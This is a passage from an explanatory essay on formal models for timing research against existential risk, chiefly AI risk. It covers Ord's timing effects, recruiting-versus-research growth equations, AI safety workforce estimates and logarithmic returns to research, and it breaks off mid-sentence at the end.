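# Formal models of when to do research against existential risk

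## The question of timing and the effects that pull each way

An existential risk threatens the survival or development of humanity (Thorstad, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, 2022). The usual candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and very capable artificial intelligence (AI). Research can lower some of these risks, for example by finding ways to make AI systems do what people intend, but its value depends a good deal on its timing. A timing model uses equations to compare the value of doing the same work at different dates. Most existing models concern risk from AI.

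In these models, a community has a limited amount of research labor each year, meaning skilled working time spent on reducing the risk, measured in researcher-years. It can put that labor into direct research, which is work on the problem itself, or into capacity building, which is recruiting, training and organizing people so that more labor is available later. The deadline is the date by which the community needs a solution. In most of the models this is the arrival of very capable AI, and nobody knows when that will be. Researcher time left idle is lost, so delaying direct research only makes sense if the community has a better use for that time.

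The models compare the marginal value of work at different dates, which is the gain from one more unit of work given everything else that people will do. One more researcher may matter a lot if only nine others will work on a problem before the deadline, but very little if nine thousand will, however important the problem is.

### Ord's five effects

The usual starting point is the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Ord describes one effect that makes later work more valuable and four that can make earlier work more valuable.

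The reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the less clearly people see its form, its likelihood and the best response. His example is a researcher who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. It may turn out that AI was not the most pressing risk, that she picked the wrong part of the AI problem, or that regulation mattered more than technical work. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway. Nobody could blame her for not foreseeing this, but she would have known more and taken less risk if she had started later.

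The development of AI has since provided an example. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, Ord points out that nine years earlier there were no large language models and no transformers, the network design they are built on. Anyone who tailored safety methods to the leading systems of early 2017 did so without knowing about the systems that would later matter.

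Ord's example mixes two kinds of wasted work that a model has to separate. Misdirected work doesn't address the actual problem, and better foresight would prevent it. Duplicated work does address the problem but adds nothing because other people would have solved it in time, so the amount of duplication depends on who else works on the problem.

Ord's first reason to start early is course setting, which means checking whether the community is heading in the right direction and changing course if it isn't. Suppose effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time) are training many specialists for one particular risk when they should be training people with more general skills. Each year adds more specialists who may turn out to have the wrong training, so a correction in year two prevents more wasted training than the same correction in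 year twenty. Ord counted writing his own essay as course setting.

Ord used "self-improvement" to mean lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. A university degree is worth more at the start of a career than near its end, because the graduate has longer to use it. Similarly, an organization that becomes more efficient early has longer to benefit. Ord thought it particularly important for an organization or movement to lower its own risk of collapse.

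Growth means using labor now to obtain more labor later. The simplest way is to invest money. Someone who works an hour and invests the earnings at a real return of a few percent can buy twice as much labor two or three decades later. Recruiting can produce growth much faster, since recruits may recruit others. Ord thought that a movement could grow by double-digit percentages for a time, and that one early hour spent building it might well bring a hundred hours later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives some support for that growth rate, putting the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 percent a year. Ord's example is Giving What We Can, an organization for people who give part of their income to charity. He and the philosopher William MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people had joined 17 years later.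 Both are cases in which growth worked, and a fair estimate would also have to count the movements that failed.

Growth also levels off once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest. Ord suggested that long-term planners should then treat the whole period of growth as a single improvement. For example, an organization that could once raise \$10,000 a year and can now raise \$1,000,000 will not keep growing a hundredfold. He also warned that rapid growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to fall apart.

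The last effect, serial depth, is that some work has to happen in order. Extra crews do not let builders put up the tenth story of a skyscraper before the ninth. If protection against a risk needs a long chain of results, each resting on the one before, a community that holds its researchers back until the final year will not finish in time. Ord was least certain about this effect. The examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most, which would justify starting direct research a little before the deadline, but hardly decades before. Fundamental research may well have longer chains, but he had no figure for it.

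Serial depth is the only one of the four early effects that directly supports early work on the problem itself. The other three, course setting, self-improvement and growth, support early work on the community that will later face the problem.

### Capacity first, with exceptions

Ord wrote that, because of nearsightedness, specific research done now could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Labor devoted to growth or to finding a better direction could quite plausibly produce ten times as much value. Both figures are judgments without data or derivation, and Ord did not specify the baseline for the tenfold gain. If the baseline is direct research done late, growth work now is worth at least a hundred times as much as direct research now. If the baseline is direct research done now, the advantage is tenfold, and an hour of recruiting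 today is worth at most about as much as an hour of research near the deadline. Capacity building beats early research on either reading, but with much less room for error on the second.

He concluded that the community should devote more of the coming decade to course setting, self-improvement and growth, and more of the following decades to research on specific risks. General-purpose resources such as money, political influence and committed advocates suit the early period because they largely avoid the problem of nearsightedness, since they can be directed later to whatever turns out to matter. He expected career advice to shift in the same order, from movement building or course setting, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work. His advice concerned the community's overall mix of work and left room for some direct research from the beginning.

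Ord named several cases in which early direct research is worth doing because of its effect on course setting, self-improvement or growth. It may show whether a risk is credible, or which part of it deserves attention. It may give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, whose labor could far exceed the original effort. And a movement that stays abstract for too long will struggle to raise money or keep its members.

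A reader who replied to Ord's post in July 2014 took the point further, arguing that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do research, while people who only talk about it attract talkers. People also learn things from concrete work that they can't learn from planning, much as software teams learn by releasing an early version and adjusting it. The reader added that an outstanding AI researcher should probably do AI research and a gifted recruiter should recruit, even if the timing favors something else for the average person. A model that treats all researcher-years as interchangeable cannot represent these differences between people.

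### The distant deadline

Ord's recommended order of work depends on having enough time to follow it. He assumed roughly 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI would occur. The figure came from Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which asked experts when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median date for a 50 percent chance of this was 2040 among all respondents and 2050 among a group of leading AI researchers.

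The same survey holds a number that Ord did not use. For a 10 percent chance, the median answer was 2022, only eight years after he wrote. Recruits who need ten years of training would be of no use in that case, and a plan built on the midpoint alone passes over it. (Ord's own median, as of 2026, is 2038.)

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, addressed this gap in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). Cotton-Barratt agreed that Ord's considerations largely favor capacity building in the short term, but added two reasons for early direct research when the deadline is uncertain. First, long preparations may come to nothing because another catastrophe or an unforeseen event intervenes. Second, if the deadline comes early, only people already working on the problem can help, whereas a late deadline gives many others time to contribute. Each person's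 work is therefore a larger share of the total effort if the deadline is early, which gives it a higher marginal value where extra labor has diminishing returns. Another reader had made much the same point the day after Ord's post went up, and Ord has since accepted a version of it. In his 2026 essay, he writes that direct work on AI safety and governance gets an extra multiplier now because the area is likely to be more neglected now than later.

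A small calculation shows how much hangs on this. It is an illustration, and apart from Ord's two magnitudes its numbers come from no source. Let one researcher-year of direct research done shortly before a distant deadline be worth 1. On the reading most favorable to capacity building, direct research now is then worth 0.1 and recruiting now is worth 10. Now let *p* be the chance that the deadline comes early, before any recruit has finished training. Recruiting is then worth nothing, and direct research now is worth some amount *d*. Direct research is the better choice when

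*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × 0.1 > (1 − *p*) × 10.

If *d* is 1, the chance of an early deadline has to exceed about 91 percent for direct research to be the better choice. If *d* is 20, because hardly anyone else would be working on the problem if the deadline were early, the chance only has to exceed about 33 percent. Ord's essay contains no estimate of *d*, and without one his two magnitudes cannot determine which choice is better, even if both are right.

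Ord described his treatment of the timing question as qualitative, acknowledged that he might have missed a major effect, and suggested that quantitative models could bring large gains.

### The parts of a timing model

A model that answers his request has to specify six things.

- What carries over from one year to the next. Working hours do not, but findings, trained people, reputation and money do, and each grows or decays at its own rate. Ord's growth and self-improvement belong here. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, follow three such stocks: money, research, and influence over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board.

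- A returns curve, which gives the chance of success for each amount of cumulative research, that is, all relevant work done up to a given date. Its slope determines marginal value. Serial depth enters as a penalty on labor that arrives all at once.

- A relevance weight, the fraction of a unit of early work that still helps when the deadline comes. Ord's "less than a tenth" is close to an estimate of this weight, except that he also counted work that others would have done anyway. Course setting is awkward to place, because it acts on the relevance of all the work that comes after it.

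- A deadline distribution, which gives a probability for each possible date. Its shape depends on the risk. The topic page *Timing of existential risk mitigation* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, contrasts asteroids, whose danger is spread roughly evenly over time, with climate change, whose effects are likely to be moderate in the near term and potentially large in the long term.

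- A supply of future labor, including labor that the community does not control. For AI risk, some of it may come from AI systems. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* takes issue with a claim one sometimes hears, that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time" and that present work is therefore marginal. Forethought adds that once an AI system can do a given job, money can put as many copies to work on it as the buyer likes, with none of the delay of finding and training people.

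- An objective, the single quantity that the schedule should maximize. Cook and Corlouer use the probability that AGI goes well. They work out the chance of success for each possible arrival date, weight it by the probability of that date, and discount later dates for the possibility that some other catastrophe comes first. A planner who cared only about the next ten years could feed the same stocks, curves and probabilities into the model and get a different schedule out.

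## Why labor cannot be saved and how it compounds

A timing model needs a rule for how each resource carries over from one year to the next. The rule for money is familiar. If *M* is the balance of a fund, *r* the yearly rate of return and *x* the rate of spending, then

d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x*.

The fund earns interest on money it does not spend. At a return of 5 percent, \$100 grows to about \$165 in ten years.

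Working time has no such balance. What a community carries over instead, such as trained people and findings, takes working time to produce.

### Patient giving

Some philanthropists favor investing their money now to give more later, which is called patient philanthropy. Trammell (2018), in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, argues for it from how markets set interest rates. Suppose investors can earn 7 percent a year and discount their own future welfare by 2 percent a year simply because it comes later. If they are content with that return, the cost of producing a unit of welfare must be rising by only about 5 percent a year. A donor who cares equally about people now and later can then do about 2 percent more good by waiting a year.

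Taken literally, the argument implies that the donor should wait forever. Trammell answers that the chance to invest on such good terms must eventually end. If it ends because the world is about to end, and nothing else interferes, the best plan is to keep investing and give everything away on the last day.

Trammell meant this only for donors who want to raise welfare around the time they spend the money, and he later edited the post to say that it does not apply to research funding. For existential risk, one of the two rates being compared is unknown. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* points out that no simple model or empirical finding shows how the cost of reducing such a risk changes over time. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) models a more general problem in which costs, interest rates and discount rates can all vary, but a donor would still have to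 supply their values.

Labor cannot be saved as money can, which is a more basic difficulty than missing numbers. A fund can spend ten years of savings in an afternoon, but a hundred researchers who have waited ten years can still do only a day's work each on the last day. A dollar therefore stays equally useful up to the deadline, as long as prices hold steady and there is something to buy, while the value of an extra researcher shrinks with the time left to work. Money also grows without any work by its owner. A research community grows through its own efforts only if some members give up research time to find and train others, and there is no market rate of return on that time.

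Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects to saving even money to give later. Someone with \$10 billion could give it to poor people today, and they could invest it at the same 7 percent. This objection is about who should save, so it doesn't apply to working time, which neither the donor nor the recipient can save.

The nearest equivalents of saving labor are the investments that Ord grouped under self-improvement and growth, such as studying, earning money to hire people later, and recruiting. A researcher can also write up a result or build a tool that spares later researchers the same work. Only recruiting and training could compound quickly, and even their value fades as people leave. *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere 2020, draft) treats money and labor together, but recruitment alone is enough to show how compounding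 works.

### Recruit first, then research

Let *L* be the number of researchers and *s* the share of their time that goes into recruiting and training. Let *g* be the yield, meaning the number of new researchers that one researcher-year of recruiting and training produces, and let *δ* be the rate at which researchers leave. Then

d*L*/d*t* = *gsL* − *δL*.

The rest of their time goes into direct research, so the community does (1 − *s*)*L* researcher-years of it per year.

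Suppose that everybody knows the deadline, nobody leaves, and the aim is to finish as many researcher-years of direct research as possible. With *τ* years left, a researcher can spend the next month doing research, which adds one month of research, or recruiting, which adds *g*/12 new people. Each recruit can do research for *τ* years, so a month of recruiting adds *gτ* months of research. Recruiting is better when *gτ* is greater than 1, which means more than 1/*g* years remain.

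The advantage of building capacity is even larger further from the deadline, because the new people can recruit others before they turn to research. The best plan is therefore for everyone to build capacity until 1/*g* years remain, and then switch to direct research.

Suppose there is one researcher, a deadline ten years away and a yield of 0.3. The switch from recruiting to research comes after 6.7 years, when the community has grown to 7.4 people. They do research for the remaining 3.3 years and finish about 24.6 researcher-years, against 10 if the original researcher had only done research. With only three years left, she should never recruit. A year of recruiting would leave 1.35 people with two years each, or 2.7 researcher-years, compared with the 3 she could do alone.

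A community that starts with one person and has *T* years, with *T* longer than 1/*g*, completes exp(*gT* − 1)/*g* researcher-years of research. Here exp(*y*) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power *y*. This total depends heavily on the yield, as these illustrative figures for a ten-year deadline show.

| Yield *g* | Years left at the switch | Researcher-years under the best plan |
|---|---|---|
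| 0.10 | no recruiting | 10 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 11 |
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 13.6 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 24.6 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 109 |

Switching from recruiting to research at the wrong time loses much less research, unless the error is large. With a yield of 0.3, switching after either five or eight years still gives about 22 researcher-years. Recruiting until the last six months gives only 8.6, which is worse than never recruiting at all. The best plan produces no research in its first 6.7 years, so the choice changes when nobody knows the deadline.

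Attrition makes the switch from recruiting to research come earlier, because recruits who may leave do less research on average. If a tenth of researchers leave each year (*δ* = 0.1), a recruit with *τ* years ahead can expect to do (1 − exp(−*δτ*))/*δ* years of research. The switch comes when *g* times this quantity equals 1, which is −ln(1 − *δ*/*g*)/*δ* years before the deadline. With a yield of 0.3, that is about 4.1 years. The ten-year total falls to about 10.9 researcher-years, compared with 6.3 from doing research throughout. If people leave at least as fast as full-time recruiting can bring them in, recruiting never produces more research than doing research directly.

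The formula can also be used to check Ord's suggestion that an early hour of movement building could well bring a hundred later hours. In the model without attrition, an hour of recruiting at the start is worth exp(*gT* − 1) hours of research, which is also the factor by which the community grows before it switches to research. Over 30 years, a hundredfold return requires a yield of about 0.19 and a community that grows to a hundred times its original size. That is possible for a very small movement, but only if growth does not level off before the switch.

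### Growth that levels off

Recruiters usually reach the most interested people first, so the yield from recruiting falls as the community grows. A simple way to model this is to multiply the yield by 1 − *L*/*K*, where *K* is the largest size the community can reach. The switch to research then comes when *g*(1 − *L*/*K*)*τ* falls to 1. In the ten-year illustration, a ceiling of five times the starting size moves the switch from 6.7 years to about 3.9 and cuts the total from 24.6 researcher-years to about 13.6. Recruiting first still beats doing research for all ten years, but by about a third instead of a factor of two and a half.

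Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, centers his model on the ceiling. He describes each person by awareness, which is how much they know about a movement, and inclination, which is how favorably they see it or would see it if they knew more. The movement consists of people who are high on both. In the long run it may collapse, become generally accepted, or saturate, meaning it has all the people its work requires. It may also settle into controversy, where nearly everyone has heard of it but only some support it.

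If the eventual size is fixed, recruiting changes only how soon the movement reaches it. Cotton-Barratt supposes that a recruiting drive moves the whole growth curve forward in time. The extra work is then the area between the old curve and the new one:

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained.

His example is a movement of 10,000 people that gains ten a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits put its growth one day ahead. The benefit is one day's work from each of the 90,000 people still to join, or roughly 250 years of one person's work, so each extra recruit is worth about 25 years of work. If the movement will stop at 20,000, each is worth only 2.5 years, and if it will reach 10 million, about 2,500. The value of a recruit therefore depends almost entirely on the movement's final size, which nobody knows while the movement is small.

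This formula has no deadline, but it is easy to add one by counting the area between the curves only up to that date. The size at the deadline then replaces the eventual size. Suppose that Cotton-Barratt's movement keeps gaining ten people a day and the deadline comes when it has 20,000 members, about 2.7 years from now. Each recruit is then worth 2.7 years of work, which is the time left before the deadline. The other 22 years in his estimate come from growth after the deadline, when it is too late to help.

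The calculation makes two further assumptions that matter for research communities. The first is that a recruitment drive shifts the whole growth curve, including the number of people who have heard of the movement and might join later. Getting ten near-members to sign a form does not do this, and Cotton-Barratt would discount such gains by up to a factor of ten. The second is that growth comes mainly from the members' own efforts. If political events or a new technology are bringing people in, adding members today may do much less for the movement's later size.

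Recruiting can also reduce a movement's eventual size. Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of 10,000 people that is growing toward a million, and a controversial campaign that brings in 300 people but permanently puts off one percent of those who might have joined. The campaign loses 100 people at the movement's current size, fewer than it recruits, but 10,000 at full size. Over the period up to twenty years after growth stops, the campaign prevents more than twice as much work as it creates. He concludes that a young movement heading for controversy should usually care more about being well regarded than about being widely known.

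Cotton-Barratt also estimated that a new member of the effective altruism movement was worth about \$300,000 of direct work. He described his numbers as "basically pulled out of my head" and said he would be mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. A reader who commented on the post the same day said an error that large would not be surprising, and doubted that the movement would become very large. In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt added a drawback of growth that he had left out. Larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, so doubling the size may fall well short of doubling the value. He thought the ideal community for some problems might be quite small.

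### Recruits differ from founders

In the simple equation, recruits do a full researcher's work from the day they join. Suppose instead that training takes two years, during which recruits do no research and bring in nobody else. The switch then has to come two years earlier, with 5.3 years left if the yield is 0.3. Compounding slows from 0.30 a year to about 0.20 in the long run, and the ten-year total drops to roughly 13.6 researcher-years, as it did with the ceiling. Under these assumptions, a community that expects its deadline within five years should not start training anyone.

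Such a delay seems realistic in AI safety. Ryan Kidd, of the training program MATS, writes that training a researcher takes a long time, that many trainees drop out, and that it often requires an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors. In the equation, everyone can train recruits equally well. If only a fifth of the community can, the yield of 0.3 applies only to that fifth, and the others add nothing to growth by giving up their research. Mentors are also likely to be the people whose own research would have been worth most, so more valuable research is given up for each recruit.

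Training more people does not remove this limit. AI safety fellowships may graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, but employers still report a shortage of senior researchers to supervise them. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026 to expand its capacity.

Recruits may also be less productive. Suppose they do research half as well as the founders but recruit just as well, again with a yield of 0.3 and no attrition or delay. The founders should then return to research about 5.6 years before the deadline, while the recruits keep recruiting until 3.3 years remain. This division of labor is closer to how organizations work than everyone switching at once. Cotton-Barratt gives similar advice based on comparative advantage.

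Recruiting also yields less when some recruits end up working on something else. If only 60 percent work on the intended problem, a planner should multiply the yield by 0.6 before using the rule. The planner should count recruits who leave to do work that makes the problem worse as negative.

There is little data on retention. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 former fellows and suggests that about 80 percent work in AI safety. The true share could well be lower, because the study includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn and relies on AI tools and personal judgment to decide who counts as working in the field. The study also doesn't give a yearly attrition rate, which would be about 11 percent if 80 percent were still in the field after two years, and under 6 percent if it were after four.

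The remaining assumption is that research attracts no new researchers. Suppose instead that each researcher-year of direct research brings in *h* new researchers, compared with *g* from deliberate recruiting. The switch from recruiting to research then comes ln(*g*/(*g* − *h*))/*h* years before the deadline. With *g* at 0.3, this is about 4.1 years if *h* is 0.1 and 5.5 years if *h* is 0.2. If research attracts people as well as recruiting does, it is best to do research the whole time.

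Cotton-Barratt thought in 2015 that existential risk might be close to this case. Charities fighting global poverty could already point to programs that worked, so a lack of direct work did not hold back their growth. For existential risk, the scarcity of credible research was itself a substantial obstacle. He therefore recommended direct work, chosen mainly to show that useful work was possible, as one of the best ways to build the field. That advice applies best when there is little research to show. Once there is plenty, one more paper probably attracts fewer newcomers, and *h* falls. Neglecting either activity makes the other less productive, so some mixture is likely to beat the simple model's strict sequence.

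### How fast the AI safety workforce has grown

The growth of the AI safety field gives some idea of whether a yield of 0.3 is reasonable. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* estimated that in 2022 the field had about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. A new organization-by-organization count in 2025 gave about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is a continuous rate of about 0.34 a year, which is the kind of rate the equation uses.

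Some of that rise occurred because the later count included organizations that the earlier one had missed. A curve fitted to the later data alone gives yearly growth of 21 percent in technical staff, a continuous rate of 0.19. This figure is probably too low, because the method assigned each organization its present staff for every year since its founding, which inflates the early counts. The data show 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it began. The method put about 50 people in the field in 2015, but one researcher who was in the field then remembered at most 30. Growth from 30 to 600 in ten years would be a continuous rate of 0.30.

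The counts also depend on who qualifies as safety staff. In a March 2026 column, also published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Parmy Olson reported that the research firm Glass.ai had found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The 2025 count was about 105 people at the first three companies. Glass.ai searched public profiles and used a broad definition that included temporary fellows and people who report software flaws for a reward. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the number too low, and none supplied another. The difference between 105 and 373 is mostly due to different definitions, so it doesn't measure a year's growth.

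Research output has grown faster than staff. The number of AI safety papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, an exponential growth rate of about 0.74 a year, according to a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. The number of papers is a poor guide to the number of researchers, but most of the increase has come from researchers outside the dedicated field, which is the kind of external growth that Cotton-Barratt warned about. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a connection to a dedicated AI safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available had one.

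So the staff counts give net growth of roughly 0.2 to 0.35 a year. With no attrition or delay, a yield in that range would justify recruiting until three to five years before the deadline. But net growth and yield are different quantities. If *n* is net growth and *e* is the inflow that would have come without any recruiting, then

*g* = (*n* + *δ* − *e*)/*s*.

Suppose annual net growth is 0.2, annual attrition is 0.1 and the field spends a quarter of its time on recruiting and training. If that effort brings in every newcomer, the yield is 1.2, and recruiting is worthwhile until about ten months before the deadline. If an inflow of 0.25 a year would have come anyway, because AI was in the news or companies were hiring, the yield is 0.2, and recruiting is worthwhile only until almost seven years before the deadline. The workforce counts fit both cases equally well. They also give only an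 average yield, but a planner considering one more recruiter needs to know that recruiter's yield, which is lower if the people easiest to recruit have already joined.

Figures from a single program have the same problem. MATS had about 20 staff in the 2025 count and supported around 100 fellows twice a year. If four in five stay in the field, that comes to eight new researchers per staff-year, which would mean recruiting until six or seven weeks before the deadline. The figure of eight is not credible because it leaves out the mentors' time, the fellows' own time and their years of earlier education, and it includes fellows who would have entered the field without MATS.

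Kidd says MATS emphasizes acceleration (helping people become researchers sooner) more than conversion (bringing in people who would otherwise do something else). Unless they spend the extra year recruiting others, someone who enters the field a year early adds about one year of research, whether the deadline is five or twenty years away. Acceleration is therefore worth less than conversion when the deadline is distant, but it loses less of its value as the deadline approaches. To estimate its yield, a program would need to know how many of its fellows it converted, how much time it saved the rest, and how much research its mentors gave up to teach.

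## How the returns to research diminish

In the ten-year recruiting illustration, recruiting first produced 24.6 researcher-years, compared with 10 from doing research throughout. The returns curve determines how much the extra research improves the chance of success, and therefore how much the choice of schedule matters. With a known deadline, the curve doesn't change which schedule is best in that illustration, because more research always means a better chance.

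### One problem of unknown difficulty

Suppose a community solves a problem as soon as it has done *D* researcher-years of work, and gains nothing before then. Planners could estimate *D* fairly well for a task such as giving every child a laptop, but they may not know it to within a factor of ten for a one-off research problem. Cotton-Barratt argued that the expected returns to work on such a research problem are roughly logarithmic, so that every doubling of cumulative research adds about the same chance of success.

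The argument starts from ignorance of scale. Someone with no idea how hard a problem is has no reason to think that *D* lies between 1,000 and 10,000 rather than between 10,000 and 100,000. Let *D* therefore be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible value *x* and a highest plausible value *y*. The chance that *z* researcher-years are enough is the share of that scale lying below *z*:

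*P*(*z*) = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

The slope of this curve is the marginal value of research. One more researcher-year adds

1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)).

Suppose *x* is 1,000 researcher-years and *y* is 1,000,000. Each doubling of research then adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. That chance is 33 percent at 10,000 researcher-years and 67 percent at 100,000, and a researcher-year at 100,000 adds a tenth as much as one at 10,000. A community of 1,000 people facing the recruiting choice above would do 24,600 researcher-years instead of 10,000, about two and a half times as much, which would raise the chance of success from 33 to 46 percent.

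In a timing model, *z* is the total number of researcher-years the community will have completed by the deadline, which may be far more than it has completed so far. A researcher-year done today and one done nine years from now each add one to that total, so they are worth the same if both are still relevant at the deadline, however small the field is today. The tenfold difference in the illustration is between a deadline that arrives when the total is 10,000 and one that arrives when it is 100,000. This is why a logarithmic curve favors work aimed at early deadlines.

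The derivation only suits people who are very unsure of the difficulty, *D*. As a rough test, they should think no tenfold range is more than 30 percent likely to contain *D*. In the illustration, the probability for each tenfold range is 33 percent, slightly above this limit.

### After years without success

The formula describes how things look before anyone starts. If a community has done *z* researcher-years without success, *D* must be larger than *z*, and the remaining possibilities lie between *z* and *y*. The chance that the next researcher-year solves the problem is then

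1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*z*)).

In the illustration, the chance that the next researcher-year brings success is about 2.2 in 100,000 after 10,000 failed researcher-years and 0.43 in 100,000 after 100,000. It falls to a fifth, rather than to a tenth as in the original formula, because failure also brings the community closer to the assumed upper limit. Near that limit, this formula gives silly results. After 500,000 failed researcher-years, it makes success certain within the next doubling, only because somebody chose a million researcher-years as the highest plausible value.

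A Pareto distribution avoids this by having no upper limit. After *z* researcher-years of failure, the chance that the problem needs more than *k* times as many is *k* to the power −*α*, whatever *z* is. The chance that the next researcher-year succeeds is *α*/*z*. The next doubling of effort has about a 10 percent chance of success if *α* is 0.15, and a 50 percent chance if *α* is 1. Complete ignorance of scale implies a distribution of this form but not a value for *α*, which would have to come from a broad record of solved problems. Most planners would find it easier to name a highest plausible difficulty than to estimate *α*.

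With either distribution, there is always some chance that the solution arrives tomorrow, even when everyone can see that years of work remain. This matters little to a planner estimating what one more researcher will add by a distant deadline. A more serious fault is that both distributions assume a solution exists. Before work starts, the planner can correct for this by multiplying every value by the chance that the problem is solvable, but that chance falls as research fails. In the illustration, if it starts at 50 percent, it drops to 25 percent after 100,000 researcher-years without success.

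Failure may also mean that researchers chose the wrong approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models a solver who pays a fixed cost to think of each new approach and divides her effort among those she has. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and she can't tell which. Work on a valid approach brings success at a constant rate, which is higher if the problem is easy.

A researcher who knows how hard the problem is should work on each approach for a fixed time and then drop it for good. If she doesn't know, she should go back to old approaches. In one of Wu's examples, she works on the first approach until time 1.06, on the second until 2.12, and then on both until 2.25. She returns to the first because failing with the second suggests that the problem is hard, which makes her earlier failure weaker evidence against the first approach. She keeps trying new approaches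 forever unless a hard problem might be impossible to solve, rather than just slower.

Researcher-years spent on flawed approaches can't produce a solution, which limits the returns to adding researchers. If a field has *n* approaches, each with an independent chance *v* of being valid, no amount of labor can raise its chance of success above 1 − (1 − *v*)^*n*. For three approaches with a one-in-five chance each, the ceiling is 49 percent. A field that assigns all its recruits to existing approaches will eventually reach such a ceiling, but it can raise the ceiling by having some of them find new approaches.

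### A field of many problems

Cotton-Barratt has a second derivation for fields that consist of many problems, as safety research does. The first derivation concerns what people should expect in advance, while the second suggests that the field's actual results will also follow a roughly logarithmic curve.

He assumes that the difficulties of the problems spread smoothly over several factors of ten, that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easier ones, and that no single problem is worth far more than the rest. This means there are about as many problems of difficulty 10 to 100 as of difficulty 100 to 1,000. Solving either group gives roughly the same benefit, but the harder group takes ten times the work. Each tenfold increase in cumulative research therefore gives roughly the same benefit.

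The result also depends on the order in which researchers work on the problems. If they knew the benefit and difficulty of each problem, they would start with those that offer the most benefit for the least work. If they knew only the difficulties, they would solve the easiest first. If they knew neither, they might work on all of them equally in parallel. Cotton-Barratt expected real fields to fall between full knowledge and none, and found that returns are roughly logarithmic in both of those cases.

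He tested the case of no knowledge in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. As the work done rose from 200 units to 1,000, the marginal return fell by a factor of about 4, compared with 5 under the logarithmic rule. From 1,000 to 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under the rule. With 200 problems instead of 100, it fell by a factor of 1.9 over that second range.

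The rule fits better when researchers solve the same 100 problems in order of difficulty. A short calculation gives factors of about 4.6 and 1.98 for the two falls in returns, compared with 5 and 2 under the rule. Returns in the spreadsheet fell less than the rule predicts because the number of open problems kept shrinking, so each remaining problem received more labor. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this happens often, since the number of questions in a field usually grows as people work on it.

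The assumption that difficulty and value are unrelated is less secure. In a model by Carnehl and Schneider (2021), the novelty of a question determines both how valuable the answer is and how hard it is to find. If problems ten times as hard were twice as valuable on average, each tenfold increase in research would bring twice as much benefit as the one before. Returns to each researcher-year would still diminish, but more slowly than under the logarithmic rule.

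### Evidence from science and industry

If a field's resources grow exponentially and its returns are logarithmic, its total output should rise in a straight line, which can be checked against historical data. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries accumulate at a steady pace while resources grow exponentially, and inferred that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt reached the same conclusion from theory before he knew of Rescher's work.

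Drug development fits the pattern quite well. According to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the US regulator approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, but approvals per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell doesn't think researchers having made the easy discoveries first is the whole explanation. Old drugs become cheap when their patents expire, which leaves little profit in improving on them and pushes companies toward diseases that have resisted treatment. The laboratory models for those diseases are also poor at predicting which drugs will work in patients.

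Yearly approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, which the rule does not predict. This is partly because genetic methods help with rare diseases. The improvement may not last. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies, puts the cost of a new drug above \$3.5 billion and describes a continuing struggle despite recent stabilization.

In farming, too, results have not kept pace with research effort. *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) discusses data showing that crop research grew by a factor of 6 to 24, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept rising by about 1 percent a year and corn yields by about 3 percent, with some sign of decline. According to an OECD volume, broader measures of American farm technology show a slowdown that climate and pests do not easily explain.

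Cotton-Barratt also cites experience curves, in which each doubling of production lowers a good's cost by a fixed percentage. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern if producers' effort at learning grows with production and if the effects of breakthroughs multiply, so that two breakthroughs that each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter.

The crop and cost figures depend on the choice of units. A yield that grows by 1 percent a year follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but in tons per hectare its growth is exponential. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, discuss this problem for an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

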